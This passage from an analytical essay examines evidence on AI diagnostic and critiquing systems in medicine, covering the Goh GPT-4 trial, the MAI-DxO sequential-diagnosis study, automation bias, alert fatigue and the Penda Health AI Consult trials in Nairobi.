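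The gap between 76% and 92% made the trial famous and goes directly against the second claim, but the evidence for the gap is weaker than it appears. The significance test Goh and colleagues report compares GPT-4 with the control group, which GPT-4 beat by 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. The assisted group did about 2 points better than the control group, so GPT-4's lead over the assisted group would be roughly 14 points, and an interval of the same width would start at about zero. The interval is wide because GPT-4's score is based on 18 answers to six cases.

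The scores also do not measure how often anyone was right. GPT-4 could earn points by fully listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which takes it seconds. A physician with an hour for six cases might write only two good reasons and lose points without being any worse at diagnosis.

GPT-4 also had human help when it was tested without physicians. Researchers had refined its instructions through several rounds before the test, and they gave it the case together with the questions from the grid. The physicians received no training in how to write prompts, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had never used such chatbots or used them less than once a month. The comparison is therefore partly between mostly inexperienced users and researchers who had practiced with the tool. Randolph Miller's explanation for QMR's decline, that a lecture and a demonstration were not enough to make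 good users, would also fit this result.

But poor prompting cannot easily explain the whole gap. A physician who pasted in the whole case and asked for a diagnosis would presumably have received much of the answer the researchers got. If he still scored 76%, he must have left out some of that answer or preferred his own. Goh and colleagues saved the transcripts but do not report how often physicians overrode a correct suggestion, so the share of the gap due to wrong overrides is unknown.

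One of their suggestions for closing the gap is a chatbot that points out findings that do not fit the physician's differential diagnosis. This would be a critiquing system, and it would supply the list of unexplained findings that QMR's critique of a diagnosis lacked. Their trial did not test one. The physicians could ask GPT-4 for an answer, as they would ask an oracle, or ask it to criticize their own diagnosis, but they were not required to do either. A later randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration, and belongs with the experiments on the order of advice.

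### Back to the clinicopathological cases

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI (2025) used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. The Pittsburgh group had tested INTERNIST-1 on the same kind of case. Earlier tests of language models on such cases had presented all the findings at once, but in this study the diagnostician had to ask for them.

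Each case began with a summary of two or three sentences. One described a 29-year-old woman admitted with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around one tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs had not relieved. The diagnostician could then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, had the full case and released a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the published case did not include a test, the Gatekeeper invented a result consistent with the rest, because a reply of "not available" would have hinted that the request would not lead to the diagnosis. A third model scored the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Nori and colleagues also estimated what the visits and tests would have cost.

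| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, median 12 years of experience | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 were OpenAI models. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks tests that distinguish between them, and "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would add little. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and for tests that could disprove it, so the program both proposes diagnoses and critiques them.

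The generalists' 20% is not comparable with the 65% that hospital clinicians reached in the INTERNIST-1 test. Those clinicians had treated the patients themselves, whereas Nori and colleagues gave generalists a few sentences about diseases that would often go to a specialist. A fourfold lead on cases that a journal chose for their difficulty also does not imply the same lead in a clinic, where most patients have something common. A program that favors rare diagnoses does well on such cases but might order too many tests for ordinary patients. Even on the journal's cases, o3's workups cost more than twice as much as the physicians', although MAI-DxO achieved about the same accuracy as o3 at a lower cost than the physicians.

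For the second claim, the study has the same limitation as Berner's. Nori and colleagues scored physicians and programs separately, so it is unknown how a physician would have responded to MAI-DxO's answers. But at 85.5% accuracy, the formula requires a physician to correct the program's errors at about six times the rate at which he rejects its correct answers. A physician who solves one in five of these cases himself seems unlikely to manage that unless the program's errors are easy for him to notice.

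### Written cases and patients

All of these studies used written cases, and physicians do most of the work of writing up a patient as a case. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had selected and summarized the information in the study's six cases, so the study did not test interviewing or data collection. Randolph Miller had made much the same point against Mazoué, arguing that choosing what to ask and record is already part of diagnosis.

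Nori and colleagues removed part of this help by making the diagnostician think of the questions. But the Gatekeeper answered in clinical language and from a complete file, which few patients could do. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged only eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. This shows that the Gatekeeper kept to the rules, but not that it answered as a patient would.

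Trials on real patients exist for narrower tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review with searches up to August 2026, finds that AI helped physicians detect abnormalities in images. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload was 44% lower. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, physicians found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when a program marked suspicious spots on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it.

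These are better evidence than any written case that physician and program together do better than the physician alone, but they do not test whether the pair does better than the program alone. In colonoscopy the program cannot work alone, because somebody has to steer the instrument. A screening program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs is designed to work alone. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, with no specialist checking its readings. Like automatic electrocardiogram reading, it answers one question about one kind of record.

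Sánchez calls the trial by Goh and colleagues the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but the review left out preprints and selected its studies by judgment, so it can't support that claim for the whole field. Its contrast between reading images and open-ended diagnosis is still useful. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and see whether the program is right, which makes r high and w low. A physician who reads an argument for an unfamiliar disease has no such quick check. Even for images, Sánchez reports experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the program was wrong, and a trial in which physicians trained in the use of AI still followed a model's incorrect advice. This is automation bias, the habit of relying on a program's advice, or on the absence of advice, instead of checking for oneself.

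Another study in the review raises a difficulty for Friedman's theorem. After physicians had used AI routinely in colonoscopy, their detection rate without it was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without randomization, so something else may have caused the drop. But if AI use did cause it, a physician could do better with a program than without it partly because using the program had made his unassisted performance worse. A hospital would need to compare his performance with the program to his performance before he ever used it.

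### The premises of the 1980s

The premise that programs reason too poorly to be trusted with the diagnosis has weakened the most. Randolph Miller relied on it in 1990 when he answered Mazoué's proposal to let the program diagnose, and it was true of every program then available. It is no longer a safe assumption for written cases. Language models have outscored physicians on both Berner's old cases and the journal's hardest ones, and Nori and colleagues' programs did so while choosing their own questions and tests.

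The complaint that consultations take too long is also weaker now. GPT-4 accepts ordinary English instead of INTERNIST-1's fixed vocabulary, and physicians with access to it took a median of under nine minutes per case, including filling in the grid. They started from a typed summary, so a physician with a new patient would still have to write one or let the program read the record.

The belief that a physician's judgment makes the final answer more accurate than the program's is now the one that most needs evidence. One small trial counts against it, though that trial used an old model and untrained users, and its scoring method may have favored the program. The other studies don't support the belief for diagnosis from a full set of findings. Physicians might still improve accuracy under arrangements these studies didn't test, such as having the program point out only the findings that contradict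 the physician's diagnosis. They might also improve it when they know something the program does not, which a written case seldom allows.

These findings don't affect arguments that never depended on accuracy, such as who is accountable to the patient and how much diagnosis a patient wants. The studies also concern diagnosis, where a pathologist can eventually say who was right. When several plans are acceptable, as with the anesthetics that ATTENDING critiqued, there is no single correct answer that the program could reach more often than the physician, so a score like Nori's could not be calculated.

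## Whether advice should come before or after the physician's own plan

ATTENDING could not comment until the anesthetist had entered a plan, whereas the physicians in the GPT-4 trial could ask for an answer before thinking about the case. The argument from responsibility is a reason for having physicians plan first only if people judge less independently after seeing an answer.

Showing the program's advice first risks automation bias, while having the physician make a plan first risks anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to one's first idea. Suppose a woman has a fever and shortness of breath caused by a blood clot in the lung. If the program first suggests pneumonia, the physician may never ask about her swollen leg. If he has already written down pneumonia and the program then suggests a clot, he may look for reasons to dismiss the suggestion.

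Asking the physician to commit to a plan before seeing the program's advice makes him less likely to adopt the program's mistakes but more likely to keep his own. This tradeoff is worthwhile when he would have avoided the program's mistakes by thinking for himself. It is not worthwhile when his first ideas are usually worse than the program's, so the case for asking him first weakens as programs improve.

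How well a critic can correct a physician who has anchored on his own plan also depends on why he went wrong. Silverman and Wenig distinguish facts that an expert knows but neglects from facts that he does not know. A reminder may be enough for a neglected fact, as when a physician knows that a swollen leg suggests a clot but has not thought of it. If he does not know the fact, the critic needs to teach it on the spot, because a physician who has never heard that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy cannot judge whether the criticism is sound.

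### Experiments on the order of advice

An early experiment on faulty advice comes from aviation. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, asked pilots and airline dispatchers to reroute flights around bad weather. In one version of the software, the user sketched a route and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use and arrival time. In another, the computer proposed a route at once. One of its proposals was poor because the program did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. People who saw this proposal early chose it more often than people who had started with their own sketch, although both groups had the same weather information. Seeing the proposal early also affected how they assessed the weather, which made them less able to notice the mistake.

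Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested a critiquing program in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to identify the antibodies in the patient's blood, because some of them would attack the donor's cells. The technologist tests the blood against cells of known types and rules out antibodies one by one. The program tracked these steps on the screen and displayed a warning as soon as one of them broke a rule of good practice. Technologists who had the program's criticism misidentified fewer antibodies than colleagues who used the same screens with the criticism switched off. This supports critiquing over no help, but it does not show that an oracle with the same knowledge would have done worse, since no group received the program's answer first.

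In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with a language model's recommendations. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, three of the six recommendations were deliberately wrong. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% in the group given sound advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, accuracy in the three affected cases fell by about twice the average, or more than 20 percentage points. The training did not protect the physicians from the errors, but the trial cannot show whether committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice would have helped, because no group had to do so.

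Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians that used a version of GPT-4 set up for joint work on a diagnosis. The model gave its opinion before the clinician in one arm and after the clinician in the other. In both arms, it then wrote a synthesis that listed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences. A comparison group had only conventional resources.

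| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model's opinion second | 82% |
| Conventional resources only | 75% |

Everett and colleagues found a benefit from both orders, and the three-point gap between them is too small in a trial of this size to rank one above the other. The result counts against the strong version of the argument for critiquing, which holds that advice does serious damage when it comes first. But both arms included some critiquing, because even clinicians who saw the model's opinion first received a synthesis comparing it with their own.

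The trial's model also evidently anchored on the clinician's list when the clinician went first, although the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. The designers of the 1980s had no reason to expect this effect. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later analysis of 58 cases, in which all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the model's in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and 3% when the model did. The low match rate when the model went first also suggests that clinicians did not simply copy its list.

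A serious problem for a critic built on a language model is that reading the physician's diagnosis along with the case may bias its assessment toward that diagnosis, in which case the physician will mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion. ATTENDING, by contrast, looked up the risks of thiopental the same way no matter who had proposed the drug. Developers can reduce the danger by having the model finish its own assessment before it receives the physician's. ONCOCIN already worked in this order, though for other reasons.

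### Evidence without a recommendation

In both orders, the program eventually gives an opinion. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller (not one of the two Millers of the 1980s) proposed leaving that opinion out. He calls the usual approach recommendation-driven because the program gives an answer and then justifies it. In his hypothesis-driven alternative, evaluative AI, the user names the possibilities and the program lists the evidence for and against each.

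One way to calculate such evidence starts from the same ratio that de Dombal's program used. The weight of evidence that a finding F gives to a disease D is:

W = log₂ [P(F | D) / P(F | not D)]

A finding that occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it has a weight of +2. One that occurs in 10% and 40% has a weight of −2. The two add up to zero, but the user sees both numbers instead of the total. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to photographs of skin and lets the user call up the features that count for and against each type of skin cancer. Earlier, QMR did something similar when it criticized a proposed diagnosis.

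Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal in behavioral experiments outside medicine. People who received evidence for and against their hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied on the program less than people who received a recommendation, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often. The method also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the ease of a plain recommendation, and that the extra effort is worthwhile mainly when the stakes are high and there is time to explore. Those conditions are more likely to hold for a puzzling diagnosis than in a busy clinic. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best where decisions have to be made at scale.

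### False alarms, overrides and silence

In routine care, most of the plans that a critiquing system checks are sound. Suppose it checks 1,000 plans, of which 5% contain a serious error. It catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound plans.

| | Plan has a serious error | Plan is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program criticizes | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Program is silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
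| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 criticisms, or 30%, are correct. The program is fairly accurate by ordinary standards, but sound plans outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so its low rate of false alarms still produces more wrong criticisms than right ones.

Tests on prepared cases easily hide this. *A generic system for critiquing physicians' prescriptions* (Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of a French critic called ASTI on prescriptions for high blood fats. The 33 general practitioners in the test entered five simulated patients. For each patient, they wrote their usual prescription and another that they thought broke the guideline. ASTI caught 84% of the prescriptions that deserved criticism and stayed silent on 94% of the others. Almost all its criticisms were correct, partly because about half of the prescriptions deserved one. If only 5% of prescriptions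 were faulty, ASTI would make 42 correct criticisms and 57 mistaken ones per thousand prescriptions at the same accuracy.

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that physicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override can be correct. In the worked example, a physician with perfect judgment would override 95 of the 135 criticisms, or 70%, which is well within that range. We therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether a physician is considering the alerts carefully or has stopped reading them.

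The second physician is the greater concern. If he dismisses 90% of the criticisms without reading them, he will on average dismiss 36 of the 40 that were right, so the program interrupts him 135 times to prevent four errors. This is usually called alert fatigue. It is the opposite of automation bias, in which a physician follows bad advice instead of ignoring good advice. The same program can cause both, for instance if a physician dismisses its warnings but is still reassured when none appears.

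In the example, 10 of the 865 plans that the program did not criticize contain a serious error. That is a rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% before the program checked the plans, so physicians can reasonably take some reassurance from a lack of criticism. But the 1.2% depends on how many kinds of error the program can detect. ASTI missed 16% of the faulty prescriptions even for a condition that its builders had covered in detail, and, like HyperCritic, it checked nothing outside its rules.

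Still, all but 3% of the general practitioners wanted automatic criticism of their prescriptions, at least weakly. But 73% thought the program interfered more than a little with their relationship with the patient, mainly because they had to code the patient's conditions in a special form. As with HyperCritic, physicians tended to write such facts as ordinary text, which the program could not read.

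### AI Consult in Nairobi

Language models can read ordinary text, which made it practical to run a critic during every visit. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built one called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its users are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care without a physician present.

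Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda arrived at the design. In a first version, from 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get comments. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored comments that were correct. The second version runs by itself. Whenever the clinician leaves a field in the electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the model reviews what he has written so far. It returns one of three colors:

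- green, a tick that indicates no concerns
- yellow, a bell that the clinician may open or ignore
- red, a window that he has to read and acknowledge before he can continue

AI Consult is a critiquing system in the 1980s sense, because the clinician always enters a decision first. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. When the advice appeared only as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or the laboratory, clinicians had already explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda also had to loosen the threshold for red warnings, because early versions flagged gaps in the history that were normal in its clinics. It later added a green tick, because without one clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was still coming.

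From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the program to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. For those without access, the model ran invisibly so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The main results cover the period from March 1 onward. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it.

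| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error | Approximate error rate without and with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

These are useful reductions from a very high starting point. However, when two raters judged the same visit, their agreement on what counted as an error was only fair by the usual statistical measure.

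Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the program were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). Follow-up calls reached fewer than four in ten patients, and most people with a minor illness recover whatever the clinician does, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

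Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still standing. At first the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so the program made almost no difference. Penda then started a campaign in which managers explained the program, colleagues coached each other every week, and clinicians were told how their rates compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the program and stayed at 40% among the others. In the first month, before the campaign, treatment errors had been only 4.3% lower with the program, with a confidence interval that included zero.

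The share of visits in which the model's first response to the clinician's draft was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, among clinicians who had the program, but did not fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Perry Miller hoped for the same effect when he used ATTENDING to teach residents. But clinicians may also have learned what to write to keep the window from appearing. Their notes grew longer, and the reduction in treatment errors was larger when GPT-4.1 rated the visits (21.5%) than when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a program that checks notes may improve the notes more than the care.

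The campaign also makes the clinician's final decision less free. A clinician whose managers compare him with his colleagues on how many red alerts he leaves unresolved has a reason to follow an alert even when he is right to disagree. Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally good, which justifies some pressure. If the program were less accurate, the same pressure would lead clinicians to follow more of its mistakes.

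Korom and colleagues also report how often the raters found an error after each final color, which is the best available evidence on silence.

| Part of the visit | Error rate after red | After yellow | After green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colors were informative for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even so, raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits that the program marked green. Disagreement among raters accounts for some of these errors, but a clinician who takes the tick as approval of his treatment will still be wrong far more often than the 1.2% in the invented example.

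OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten of the others worked for Penda. The blinded ratings and the random assignment of clinicians limit how much these interests could have influenced the main result, and the team published its analysis code, though not the patient data. The interests matter more for unblinded judgments, such as the finding that the program's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 safety reports.

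### A check by physicians who saw the patients

All the raters in Nairobi worked from the notes, so they could have rated a program highly for improving the notes even if it didn't help patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later compared both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Because of a software fault, the order of the two versions was random only for the last 491 patients.

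After reading the comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them give better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The revised plans omitted needed medication slightly less often and included useless tests slightly more often.

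The results for laboratory tests were similar. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who turned out not to have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections. They did not detect more of the patients who had any of the three conditions.

The reason is that the health workers were barely better than chance at picking the good recommendations. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and drugs was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. If 150 of 300 recommendations are good and a health worker follows 100 at random, he makes about 50 improvements and 50 mistakes. The health workers had committed to a plan first, as critiquing requires, but this gave them no skill at judging the comments on it.

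Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to judge 59 of the cases from the written record. These reviewers strongly preferred the revised plans, and the share in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients saw no significant improvement. The academic reviewers had more training and may have been right about some patients, especially those with high blood pressure, where the two groups differed most. But the disagreement is a reason for caution about the Nairobi results, because those raters also had only the record. The Nigerian study is a working paper from two private clinics, and the model's advice there appears to have been weaker than at Penda.

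### The randomized trial of 2026

A larger trial of AI Consult measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the program and followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged which cases met this definition without knowing which group the patient was in. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the study. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

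Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the program and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the program were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the interval from 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the program's group and 401 to the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for any program that only gives advice.

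The trial may also have underestimated the effect because it began four days after the earlier study ended, at almost the same clinics. Some clinicians in the group without the program had therefore probably used it for weeks, and brought anything they had learned from it into the trial.

The quality of the notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan more favorably were about 1.7 times as high with the program. But the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly or in how often clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure. In Nigeria, too, records improved without a measurable change in what happened to patients.

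The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. These alerts were much better than the criticisms in the worked example, partly because errors at Penda are so common that an objection is usually warranted. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought that 716 of these decisions were unjustified. At most 232 of those were outright refusals, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. Most of the unjustified decisions therefore came from clinicians who followed only part of the advice, which a count of overrides would not reveal. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no incentives for following the program.

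Automation bias appears in an earlier set of records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to ask for comments. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, however, clinicians removed a risk from their own first draft. The program did more good than harm if the two kinds of risk were equally serious, but the reviewers' counts do not establish that they were.

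Penda's own team had audited 100 visits with the 2024 version and found no harmful advice. If the rate were 7.8%, about eight cases would be expected, and the chance of finding none would be well below one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably defined harm differently, which is a reason to prefer outside reviewers.

The clinicians in these visits wrote their own notes before they saw the model's comments. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they were not following the model blindly, but more than half of the harmful recommendations still ended up in the record.
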